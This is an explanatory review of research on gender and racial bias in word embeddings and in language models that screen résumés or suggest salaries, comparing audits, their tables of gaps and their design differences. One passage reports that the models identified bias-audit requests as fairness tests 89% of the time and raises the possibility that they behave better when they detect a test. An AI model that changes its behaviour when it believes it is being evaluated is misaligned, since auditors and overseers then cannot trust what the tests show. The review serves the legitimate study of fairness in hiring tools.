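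The effect also appeared in pairs of words with no obvious link to gender. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and by the researchers' measure, gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". Listing a hobby on a résumé could therefore change the résumé's score for a particular job.

The paper is best known for its analogies. A program generated them by looking for pairs of words that differ in the same way as "she" and "he". Ten people rated each of 150 pairs, and for 29 of the pairs, at least five of the ten saw a stereotype. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, accept that embeddings contain human biases but argue that analogies are a poor way to test for bias, and that the way researchers used analogies may have exaggerated some biases and hidden others.

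A test published in 2017 does not depend on analogies. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, took a word *w*, a set of female words *A* and a set of male words *B*, and calculated

s(w, A, B) = average cosine similarity of w to A − average cosine similarity of w to B

A positive score means the word lies closer to the female words. Across 50 occupations, a standardised version of this score correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of US workers in each occupation who were women. In a related test, men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft, gives the maximum effect size as 2.

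One can read the 0.90 correlation as accurate knowledge about the labour market. The draft argues that prejudice differs from other learned associations only in its harmful consequences, so removing it takes knowledge of society as well as an algorithm. An embedding that reflects that most nurses are women is harmless until an employer uses it to choose between a woman and a man applying for a nursing job. Caliskan and colleagues named résumé screening as a use where such associations could lead to prejudiced outcomes.

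Bolukbasi and colleagues described how that might happen in a search for computer science students that finds two web pages, identical except that one belongs to John and the other to Mary. If the embedding places "John" closer to computing terms, John's page ranks higher. Bolukbasi's team also proposed a way to remove gender stereotypes from embeddings, but Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that such methods mostly hid the gender information, which remained in the distances between supposedly neutral words.

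### Ranking résumés by similarity

Wilson and Caliskan tested the idea on résumés, using three newer models that produce one embedding for a whole document: E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. These models are far from independent, since all three descend from the same language model, Mistral-7B, and SFR's developers built it on top of E5.

The experiment used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from public datasets, covering nine occupations: chief executives, marketing and sales managers, other managers, human resources workers, accountants, engineers, secondary school teachers, designers and sales workers. Wilson and Caliskan put a name at the top of each résumé, always with the surname Williams, and used 20 first names for each of four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each job description, they ranked the résumés from that occupation by cosine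 similarity and selected the top 10%. They then tested whether the selected résumés were evenly split between the groups. With three models and nine occupations, there were 27 tests for each comparison.

| Groups compared (first / second) | Tests favouring the first group | Tests favouring the second group | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| White men / white women | 5 | 7 | 15 |
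| Black men / Black women | 4 | 18 | 5 |
| White women / Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| White men / Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Men / women, name and job title only | 14 | 9 | 4 |

Men's names did better in 52% of the gender tests and women's in 11%. These shares of tests do not show how much more often the software selected men. With thousands of selections in each test, even a small difference can be statistically significant. White men's names had a higher selection rate than Black men's in all 27 tests comparing them, but the software could still have selected many Black men. The researchers blur this distinction in their own summary for the Brookings Institution, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), which says that Black men's names, compared with white men's, were "selected 0% of the time".

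The overall gender result is also hard to reconcile with the results by race. White women's names did better than white men's slightly more often than the reverse, and Black women's names did better than Black men's in two-thirds of the tests, yet men's names did better when the researchers combined the races. This could happen because each test takes the top 10% of a different pool, but the paper does not explain it. The evidence that these models put Black men last is stronger than the evidence that they prefer men in general. But the result for Black men may partly reflect religion, as signaled by names such as Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad.

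Unlike in *Bias in Bios*, the models' preferences did not follow the gender make-up of each occupation. The three tests that favoured women all used GritLM, and one of them was for engineers, only 15% of whom are women in the US. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat male and white as a general default.

Shortening the résumés to a name and a job title increased the number of tests with significant gender gaps from 17 to 23. A name makes up more of a short document, so it has more influence on the embedding. But all the additional gaps favoured women.

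The choice of names mattered even more. In the main experiment, the researchers chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black ones in Dolma, a large collection of text for training language models, to reflect the difference in population. White names did better in about 85% of the race tests. When the researchers used white names about as common as the Black ones, Black names did better in 52% of tests and white names in 22%.

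They report this check only for race, but the same problem could affect the gender results. In their list, the median name for Black men appears about 1.8 million times in Dolma, and the median name for Black women about 0.5 million times. If common names do better, that would help men in the combined comparison, but it cannot explain why Black women's names did better than Black men's.

Software can thus pick up gender from an employer's past choices, from accurate data about who does which job, or from ordinary text, and deleting the gender field does not prevent this. None of these studies followed real applicants, so how often women lost interviews as a result is unknown. Current language models may not behave the same way when judging résumés. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured men, and most of the others favoured women.

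## Do language models favour men or women when they judge résumés?

Most language models that researchers have audited slightly favour women, although the most recent audit with gender results found no significant gap. Gao and colleagues asked models for a yes or no on each candidate. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked for a score out of 100, and *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) asked for a rating from 1 to 5. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) made models choose between a woman's CV and a man's. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tried three formats on newer models.

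| Audit | Task | Applications | Models | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Say yes or no to one candidate | 48,048 woman–man pairs per model | 13 | Ten models favour women by 0.18 to 5.80 points, one favours men by 1.92 points, two show no gap |
| An and colleagues | Score one candidate from 0 to 100 | About 361,000 fictitious résumés | 5 | All five favour women; groups differ by 1 to 3 points in their chance of passing a cut-off |
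| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate one candidate from 1 to 5 | 801 real applications, each in eight versions | 11 | Women rate slightly higher, worth a few points in hiring rates |
| Rozado | Choose one of two candidates | 700 pairs of CVs, each shown twice | 22 | The models choose the woman 56.9% of the time |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rate, shortlist or rank candidates | 12 hiring profiles under 40 names | 5 | No significant gap |

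A forced choice can turn a tiny preference into a large percentage, so the 56.9% is not comparable with a callback gap, even though it looks like the largest effect in the table.

### Judging one candidate at a time

Gao and colleagues give the clearest comparison between models because they asked every model the same question about the same candidates. The last column below, calculated from their counts, shows the share of woman–man pairs in which only the woman or only the man advanced.

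| Model | Candidates advanced | Callback gap (percentage points) | Pairs with different results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 5.80, favouring women | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46% | 2.12, favouring women | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 1.85, favouring women | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 0.84, favouring women | 13.7% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 45% | 0.68, favouring women | 7.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 0.67, favouring women | 5.7% |
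| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 0.63, favouring women | 5.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 0.53, favouring women | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 0.41, favouring women | 3.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 0.18, favouring women | 2.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 45% | No significant gap | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 81% | No significant gap | 7.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 1.92, favouring men | 5.4% |

Among the ten models that favour women, the median gap is about 0.7 percentage points, or one extra woman advanced for every 150 who apply. Claude 3 Haiku is the outlier, advancing about 28% of the women and 22% of the men. Its impact ratio of roughly 0.79 is just below the four-fifths threshold, and no other model in the table comes close to that threshold. Anthropic's later Claude Haiku 4.5 has a gap one-fourteenth the size of Claude 3 Haiku's.

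GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about 10% of the women and 8% of the men, so women were about a quarter more likely to be rejected. Its impact ratio, the women's acceptance rate divided by the men's, was still close to parity at 0.98 because the model accepted nearly everyone.

The names still affected the two models without a significant gap. Gemini-2.5-flash treated the woman and the man differently in 7.8% of pairs, but it favoured the woman in 1,886 of them and the man in 1,873, so the differences nearly cancelled out. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that a model can give different answers to the same question, even at the setting Gao and colleagues used, so some of these differences may be noise.

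Instead of using pairs, An and colleagues built fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs by drawing work experience, education and skills at random from real-world distributions. They gave each résumé a name that signalled gender and race. With about 361,000 résumés, chance differences in quality should average out. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3-70b and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the résumés. According to the researchers' VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men.

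In a 2024 preprint, An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored women 0.45 points higher than men on a 100-point scale. Compared with white men, white women scored 0.22 points higher, Black women 0.38 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. The gender gap was about three times as large among Black candidates (0.68 points) as among white ones (0.22).

To see how a difference of less than half a point out of 100 could affect a job search, the researchers supposed that an employer hires everyone who reaches a certain score, and estimated how each group's chance of reaching it differed from white men's. With a cut-off of 80, about 35% of all candidates passed. White women's chance was 1.4 percentage points higher than white men's, Black women's was 1.7 points higher and Black men's was 1.4 points lower. If 35% of white men pass, then 36.4% of white women, 36.7% of Black women and 33.6%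 of Black men would pass. A white woman's odds of passing would be about 6% better than a white man's, and a Black man's about 6% worse.

A small difference in scores can have this effect because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. If it had raised the scores of one in 22 white women by five points and scored the rest exactly like white men, the average gap would be about 0.22 points. A candidate who moved from 75 to 80 would be hired instead of rejected, while one who moved from 60 to 65 would still be rejected.

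The published study reports differences of about 1 to 3 percentage points across all five models. VoxDev applies the GPT-3.5 results to the US labour force and estimates that, in entry-level jobs alone, the differences would affect about 820,000 white women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men. This estimate illustrates the scale but is not a forecast, because employers use different software and cut-offs.

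### GPT-3.5 in three audits

GPT-3.5 favours men in the audit by Gao and colleagues, but women in the one by An and colleagues and in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), an early draft of the study by Gaebler and colleagues. The studies may have used different versions of the model. Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023, and Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024.

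Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal, in which a 2023 model favoured men and later models favoured women or neither. But GPT-3.5-turbo is their only model from 2023, so if it favours women under another researcher's prompt, the evidence for a reversal between generations is weak. The evidence that later models seldom favour men is much stronger, since none of the twelve later models in their audit significantly favoured men.

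Gaebler and colleagues obtained 801 real applications for teaching jobs from a large public school district in Texas through a public records request. Each application included a résumé and a recorded interview, which the researchers transcribed with software. They made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, by changing the name, title, pronouns and college. They then gave a language model the job requirements, the résumé and the transcript. The model summarised the candidate's strengths and weaknesses and gave ratings, the last of which was a hiring recommendation from 1 ("definitely would not hire") to 5.

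Women's versions of the applications got slightly higher recommendations. In the supplement, Gaebler and colleagues convert these differences into hiring-rate gaps of a few percentage points. The gaps are largest at the highest cut-offs, so an employer who interviewed only candidates rated 5 would see a larger effect than one who interviewed everyone rated 3 or above. They also report that a model's ratings of the same application varied by around half a point from run to run, so this random variation probably mattered more than gender for any individual teacher.

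*JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) also found a preference for women. Seven of the ten models it tested were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare. This is weaker evidence than an average across jobs, because a model tested in several industries has several chances to show bias. For eight of the ten models, the bias stayed much the same when the content of the résumés changed.

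The main exception is still résumé ranking by embeddings, where Wilson and Caliskan found that men's names did better more often than women's. This software measures how similar documents are, rather than having a model judge the applicants.

### Choosing between a woman and a man

Rozado tested 22 models on 70 professions, with ten job descriptions for each. For every description, Rozado gave a model two different CVs from the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked it to choose the better candidate. Rozado then repeated the test with the names swapped. A model that ignored the names would pick the same CV both times, so each gender would be chosen once.

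Women won 56.9% of the 30,690 choices, and all 22 models favoured them by a statistically significant margin. Each pair appeared twice, so the share of pairs in which the woman won both rounds must have been about 14 percentage points higher than the share in which the man did. Gender evidently did not decide the result in most pairs.

When the same models rated the same CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10, women's average rating was only 0.09 standard deviations higher, which Rozado calls negligible. No single model showed a significant gap after correction for multiple tests. Much of the apparent strength of the preference thus comes from asking the models to choose between candidates.

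The order of the CVs had a larger effect than gender. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 chose the first significantly more often than the second. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, chose the second more often. Swapping the names put women and men first equally often, so the order did not distort the gender result. In real hiring, however, a model could choose a candidate because an applicant tracking system sorts by surname or time of arrival.

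The order in which a model sees two candidates can almost completely outweigh their gender. In *Fragile preferences*, a study of order effects, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 54.8% of mixed-gender pairs. But in those pairs it chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time, compared with 93.6% when both candidates had the same gender. Llama 3 8B chose the candidate in its preferred position in 72.3% of mixed-gender pairs and 89.2% of same-gender pairs, so gender influenced it more, though still less than position did.

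*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, extended the method to decisions beyond hiring. When 20 models chose who should receive something desirable, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, they picked the woman 56.4% of the time. When they chose who should be laid off, evicted or blamed for a failed project, they picked the man 51.3% of the time, close to even. If the models generally preferred women, they should have protected women from layoffs about as much as they favoured them for promotions.

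### The newest models

There is little evidence on models released since mid-2026. In September, Vohra and Ravikiran published tests of Qwen3.5, Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They put 40 names on each of 12 hiring profiles and asked the models for a rating from 1 to 5, a decision on whether to shortlist, or a ranking of four candidates. They ran the same tests on loan applications and emergency patients. Nine of their 36 planned comparisons were between women and men, and three of those nine were in hiring. None of the 36 was significant after correction for multiple tests.

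The strength of this result depends on the smallest gap the study could detect. For shortlisting, the researchers estimate that this was about half a percentage point between Black and white applicants. Their comparison of women and men has twice as many applications on each side, so it should be at least as sensitive. It would almost certainly have detected a gap like GPT-4o-mini's 1.85 points, but it might have missed one like Claude Haiku 4.5's 0.41 points.

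This fits the results of Gao and colleagues better than it first appears. The four 2026 models they tested (Qwen3.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemma-4-31B and GLM-5.1) all have gaps below 0.7 points, whereas three of the models from 2024 and 2025 have gaps of nearly 2 points or more. The preference for women seems to be shrinking in newer models, but the later study used only 12 hiring profiles, so it is too early to conclude that the preference has gone.

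As in the forced-choice audits, the order of the candidates affected the result. Being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four. That is roughly twice the largest effect of gender or race in the same rankings, although the study could not rule out that the two effects were equal.

### How much do the test conditions matter?

Gao and colleagues gave models bare profiles and no job descriptions, so the models may have given names unusual weight. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the gaps, but other audits that gave models more information also found that they favoured women. Gaebler and colleagues gave models whole applications, including interviews. An and colleagues added a real job advertisement to their brief prompt, once with and once without an equal-opportunity statement, and GPT-3.5 still favoured women.

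Real applicants also differ more than test candidates do. Rozado deliberately used CVs of similar quality, written by language models, and acknowledges that gender might matter less when one candidate is clearly better. Employers often face close decisions, particularly between finalists. But if the preference appears only between similarly qualified candidates, it will affect a much smaller share of real applicants than of test candidates.

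Several checks indicate that the models were responding to gender rather than to other features of the names. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated the labels, the models chose women and men equally often. Adding a line that stated the candidate's gender raised the share of choices that went to women from 56.9% to 58.9%. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to guess each applicant's gender and race, and nearly all the guesses were as intended. They also estimated the effect of each name and found that these effects were small and left the gender gap largely unchanged.

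Models also respond to stated pronouns. Candidates with pronouns after their names, "he/him" for men and "she/her" for women, won 53% of Rozado's comparisons against candidates without them. Adding pronouns helped both genders, and the effect may reflect the attitudes that pronouns suggest more than gender itself.

Many of the models in these audits are small or cheap, such as GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash and Claude 3 Haiku. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among their developers' stronger models in 2024, also favoured women in the study by An and colleagues. Rozado found no sign that larger models, or models that reason at length before answering, were less biased. Tests of cheap models are still relevant, because an employer with thousands of applications has good reason to pick one. Vohra and Ravikiran found no gap, but most of their models are both newer and larger, so either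 difference could explain the result.

A model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models requests they had received earlier and asked an open question about what each one was for. The models called a request a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when it contained the same profile under four names of different races, and never when it contained only one candidate's profile. Single-candidate audits are therefore less exposed to this problem. Rozado's audit probably is too, because it never showed the same CV twice in one request.

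When the researchers allowed ties in the ranking test, the models tied every set of candidates whose only difference was a name, a hobby or a neighbourhood. A forced choice hides this, because the model must pick a winner even when it would otherwise have ranked the candidates equally.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a November audit of hiring systems, notes that audits in this field often show which groups a model associates with which occupations, but not whether those associations affect decisions. This weakness applies less to the audits here, which recorded models' scores and decisions on particular applications.

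These objections cast more doubt on the estimated size of the bias than on its direction. Different researchers, using real and invented applications and several formats, found that models from 2024 and 2025 mostly favoured women. When models judged one candidate at a time, the difference was usually no more than a few percentage points.

### A correction or unequal treatment?

In the Manhattan Institute report, Rozado contrasts two positions on such a gap. Individual fairness requires software to treat women and men identically, while group fairness sometimes allows it to treat them differently to make outcomes more equal.

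In their preprint, An and colleagues lean towards group fairness. They argue that women face gaps in employment and income, partly because of biased recruiters, so software that slightly prefers women "has the potential to mitigate the gender bias". The abstract of the published version omits this conclusion and describes the models as having significant biases in varying directions.

Gao and colleagues argue for individual fairness. They regard neither the older preference for men nor the newer one for women as desirable, because a screener that systematically favours one group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. A man who loses an interview to an identical application under a woman's name is wronged in the same way as a woman in the reverse case, and he may not have benefited from earlier bias against women.

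The best argument for tolerating the gap is that the audits mostly change names and pronouns, while real women's résumés may also contain proxies that count against them, such as career breaks. If a model takes a point away for the break and gives half a point back for the name, removing the bonus for the name would leave women worse off. The closest evidence on whether this happens is from the draft by Gaebler and colleagues, who also looked at how GPT-3.5 rated the real applicants. Women received the top rating more often than men, and at lower cut-offs the two groups were nearly equal, which gives no sign of a hidden penalty. But the estimates were imprecise, and the applicants were teachers, two-thirds of whom were women.

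Even if correcting for hiring discrimination is a worthy aim, the models are a poor way to achieve it. In the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, some large US employers favoured men and others favoured women, so raising all women's scores equally would narrow the gap at some of these firms and widen it at others. The models in Rozado's study chose women more often in occupations that already employ more of them. In the study by An and colleagues, the models that raised women's scores mostly lowered those of Black men, who are also at a disadvantage in hiring.

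An employer who wanted to correct for past discrimination would have to choose a target, explain it and check whether the law allows it. When a language model screens the résumés, the size of the correction depends on which model the employer's vendor happens to use. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, it was 5.80 points for one model and 0.41 for another from the same company.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Huy Nghiem and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B favoured women when choosing from a set of candidates. But when the researchers had the same models set a salary for one candidate at a time, the salaries were lower on average for women than for equally qualified men.

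## Why do the audits disagree?

Most audits of language models find a small preference for women, but a few find a preference for men and some find no gap. Two causes account for much of the disagreement. Post-training makes models more likely to choose women, so the result depends on which models an audit includes. A model can also favour women for some jobs and men for others, so its average preference depends on which jobs the audit includes.

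One conflict may come from a programming error. Wilson and Caliskan's study was the main evidence that newer software ranks résumés with men's names higher. According to Pin, a recruitment software vendor, an August 2026 erratum corrects that result, attributing it to a bug in the code, but does not change the finding that white names did better than Black ones. A bug could also explain why the original gender result did not fit the separate results for white and Black candidates.

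### Before and after post-training

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared 20 instruction-tuned models with nine base models. The researchers invented candidates for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment, by drawing education, experience, grades and skills at random, mostly from official data on each occupation. They used GPT-4o to turn each profile into a résumé in neutral wording. They then made eight copies of each résumé, one for each combination of two genders, two races and whether the candidate reported a disability, and stated all three near the top. Each model chose one résumé from each of 70,800 pairs in which the candidates had different qualifications.

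A regression separated the effect of gender from that of the qualifications:

log (chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = β × (gender difference) + weighted differences in race, disability, qualifications and order

The gender difference is 1 if A is a woman and B a man, −1 if the other way round, and 0 if they have the same gender. The log discrimination ratio, β, is the logarithm of how often a model chooses a woman relative to an otherwise identical man. Zero means the model treats them equally, and a positive value means it favours women.

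For the instruction-tuned models, β was 0.119. Since e^0.119 is about 1.13, they chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, so the woman would win about 53 of every 100 pairs. An extra year of education or less than three months of work experience had about the same effect. All 20 instruction-tuned models favoured women. In Rozado's audit, women won 56.9% of choices, which would be an advantage of 32% on the same scale.

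Human employers also favour women slightly, on average. Wang and colleagues compare the models with a meta-analysis of 169 correspondence experiments from 2005 to 2020, in which women received 4% more positive responses than men. The models' figure was 13%, but the two aren't directly comparable. An employer in these experiments can call back both applicants or neither, whereas the models had to pick one. The models were also given each applicant's gender explicitly, while employers usually have to infer it from a first name. The comparison is therefore better evidence that both models and employers favour women than of how much more the models do.

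The researchers compared ten instruction-tuned models with their base versions to isolate the effect of post-training. Post-training raised the log discrimination ratio from 0.026 to 0.126, about five times its starting value.

However, post-training also made the models respond far more to everything else on the résumé. The base models' choices had almost nothing to do with qualifications, so they could hardly have shown a strong preference of any kind. The last two rows below use the regression to express the advantage of being a woman in terms of qualifications.

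| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of being a woman | 0.026 | 0.126 |
| Effect of one more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| Effect of one more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 |
| Being a woman is worth, in education | 1.2 years | 1.3 years |
| Being a woman is worth, in work experience | 3.3 months | 3.8 months |

By this measure the advantage barely grew. The weight on gender rose by a larger factor than the weight on any qualification, and this affects applicants because the decision now depends more on gender. But the base models already slightly preferred women, and much of the effect of post-training was to make nearly random answers consistent.

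### How gender enters the decision

Wang and colleagues looked for two patterns that economists have found among human employers. Both resemble statistical discrimination, in which an employer uses an applicant's group to guess qualities the application doesn't show.

In one pattern, the same credentials help a woman more than a man, as if they were a sign of greater ability in her. Among the instruction-tuned models, one additional standard deviation of general skills added 0.19 to the log odds of selection for a man and 0.32 for a woman. Work experience counted about 4% more for women. The preference for women is therefore strongest among highly skilled candidates. By a rough calculation, it disappears when skills are one standard deviation below average.

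The other pattern is a penalty for missing information. Résumés without work experience also showed no general skills, because those skills appeared only in the descriptions of past jobs. Candidates with these résumés did badly whatever their gender. The models still favoured the women over otherwise identical men, but by about 10% instead of about 15%. Post-training strengthened the first pattern and introduced the second.

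It is still unclear whether these guesses are accurate, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If women did perform better than men with the same credentials, the first pattern would reflect a sound prediction, but it would still violate the standard of identical treatment.

To look for a cause, the researchers examined the post-training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in their sample with fully open training data. About 5% of the examples concern safety. Of these, 5.8% mention gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. Examples that advocate a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender. This matches the models' behaviour. They favoured women and Black candidates and chose disabled candidates 6% less often. But with only three groups to compare, many other differences between them could produce the same ranking. Retraining a model without these examples would be a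 much stronger test.

The researchers also measured the preference inside the models. Each layer of a language model represents the text as a list of numbers, and the researchers calculated how far changing one candidate's label from man to woman shifted these numbers towards choosing that candidate. Post-training increased the shift for women, mainly in the later layers, and by 0.267 at the last layer of the larger Olmo-3 model. For disabled candidates, post-training pushed the last layer slightly the other way. These results show roughly where the preference appears, but at the last layer the measure is so close to the model's answer that it adds little to what the choices already showed.

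Among the 13 models that Gao and colleagues audited, those that favoured Black candidates more also tended to favour women more. This offers some indirect support for a common cause in post-training.

### "Mr. X" or "Ms. X"

But post-training does not always produce a preference for women. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) tested six instruction-tuned models in *Who Gets the Callback?*, and most favoured men. For each of 332,044 English-language job postings from an Indian government portal, they asked the model which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", should get an interview. The models have roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which makes them small enough for an employer to run on its own computers.

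The share of jobs for which a model chose the woman ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. The most balanced model, Llama-3.1-8B, chose her 41.0% of the time and declined to choose in 6% of cases. These differences are much larger than the callback gaps in name-based audits, but the models received only the job and the two titles, not a résumé, so any association between the job and a gender could decide the answer.

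Most of the models recommended women for lower-paid jobs. The jobs for which Llama-3.1 chose the woman paid about 9% less than those for which it chose the man, and for Ministral they paid less than half as much. Llama-3 was an exception, choosing women for jobs that paid about 16% more.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi then adjusted each model's threshold so that it chose women for exactly half of the jobs. This necessarily removed the overall gap, but the models still chose women and men for different occupations. For Granite and Qwen, 21% of the women would have had to change occupations to match the men's distribution, and for Gemma, 38%. The models chose men for more of the construction jobs and women for more of the personal care jobs.

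The individual words in an advertisement also explained nearly half of the variation in how likely Llama-3.1 was to choose the woman. The model chose women more often when an advertisement mentioned empathy, typing or flexible hours, and men more often when it mentioned supervision, advanced coding or night shifts. About 2% of the advertisements openly asked for a man or a woman, and the models largely complied, but these were too few to account for the overall results.

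Llama-3.1-8B favours men here, but it slightly favours women in the audit by Gao and colleagues and is one of the 20 instruction-tuned models that favoured women in the study by Wang and colleagues. A difference between model generations cannot explain this, because the model is the same in all three. The Indian advertisements and the absence of résumés are more likely reasons, but we cannot tell which matters more without an experiment that changes one at a time.

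### Opposite gaps that cancel out

A third study, *Automating inequality?*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in November 2026, finds almost no average gap. Kenza Elass and three colleagues at Bocconi University in Milan had registered the plan in May 2024. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024) describes three conditions, in which the model is told that the job seeker is a woman, told that he is a man, or told nothing about gender. Registering a plan makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards, but this plan cannot have fixed the choice of models, because none of those in the published study existed at the time.

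The researchers had six models each write 60 résumés for each of 98 US occupations, 35,280 in total. They then asked models to score the candidates and suggest a salary. In *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, Antipov (2026) names OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek 3.2 and Mistral Large 3.

Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold at most a tenth of the jobs, and higher by a similar margin where they hold more than 80%. The gaps nearly cancelled out across all 98 occupations. In a simulated first round of selection, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through.

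Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that earlier studies contradicted each other because whether the gap favors men or women depends on the occupation. If so, an audit of engineers and an audit of nurses can disagree and both be correct. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, found a preference for women among applicants for teaching jobs, which mostly attract women.

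Human recruiters show a similar pattern. *Computer says 'no'* (2023), an early audit of ChatGPT, found gender bias only in certain occupations and working-hour arrangements. It compares this with field experiments in which employers discriminated against women in better-paid occupations dominated by men, and against men in worse-paid ones dominated by women. The 4% advantage for women in the human benchmark may therefore also be an average of gaps that favor women in some occupations and men in others.

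### When a model also writes the résumé

In most audits, the woman's résumé and the man's are identical apart from the gender signal. *Automating inequality?* also examines an earlier step, in which the applicant asks a language model to write the résumé. Antipov reports that the résumés written for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties that seldom lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references, a separate program could still identify the intended gender from the wording with 81% accuracy. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) cautions that this figure applies to the generated texts. An employer might identify gender less accurately from résumés that people wrote themselves.

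The researchers then separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the label. Some models gave the same document a different score when only the stated gender changed, and the wording affected the score too. An invented example for a male-dominated occupation shows how the two add up:

| | Screener is told "man" | Screener is told "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| **Résumé written for a man** | 80 | 79 |
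| **Résumé written for a woman** | 78.5 | 77.5 |

A man whose résumé was written for a man scores 80, and a woman whose résumé was written for a woman scores 77.5. The writing accounts for 1.5 points of the gap and the gender label for 1. Hiding the applicant's gender would therefore leave a gap of 1.5 points, and having the woman write a résumé like the man's would leave a gap of 1 point. With a cut-off of 78, she is rejected only when both biases apply, so an audit that tested only the writing or only the label would find that everyone passes. In a female-dominated occupation, either effect could favor women instead.

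An earlier study shows how bias in writing résumés can look like bias in screening them. According to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, researchers asked ChatGPT to write almost 17,300 résumés under women's names and as many under men's, across 54 occupations. The women's résumés described younger and less experienced people, and ChatGPT then gave them lower scores. A fair screener might also score those résumés lower for showing less experience, so the study clearly demonstrates bias only in the writing.

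When the prompt included details of the candidate's education and experience, the differences in writing shrank, but the bias in scoring persisted. The scoring bias also persisted when the prompt asked for gender neutrality. Wang and Wu call a bias statistical if it shrinks when the model is given more information about the applicant, and taste-based if it stays the same. By that definition, the writing bias is at least partly statistical, while the scoring bias looks closer to taste-based.

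A smaller study, *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026), found a related difference in wording. When asked to suggest jobs for 24 simulated Italian graduates, GPT-5 suggested similar jobs to women and men but described the two groups with different adjectives.

### Advice on pay

Salary suggestions favour men more consistently than hiring scores do. In *Automating inequality?*, models that knew the candidate's gender suggested on average 1.6% less for women, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. In occupations where the real pay gap is especially large, the difference reached about $186. Carrasco Farré points out that the average difference is far smaller than the real gender pay gap. But a woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request may take the answer as objective, and she will not see the higher figure it would have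 given a man.

Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) describes a Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 AI responses in which the same candidate got very different salary advice depending on gender. The lower salaries for women in Nghiem and colleagues' study fit the same pattern.

A model can prefer to hire women and still suggest lower pay for them. A plausible but untested explanation is that models treat the two decisions differently. When suggesting a salary, a model may estimate what such a person earns, based on training text that reflects a labour market in which women earn less. When choosing whom to hire, it may judge merit instead, and post-training may shift that judgement more strongly towards women.

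### Which differences in design matter?

The audits differ in so many ways at once that no single pair of them isolates one cause.

| Audit | What the model judged | Signal of gender | Labour market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two résumés of different quality | Stated | US | Favours women, more so in better-paid jobs |
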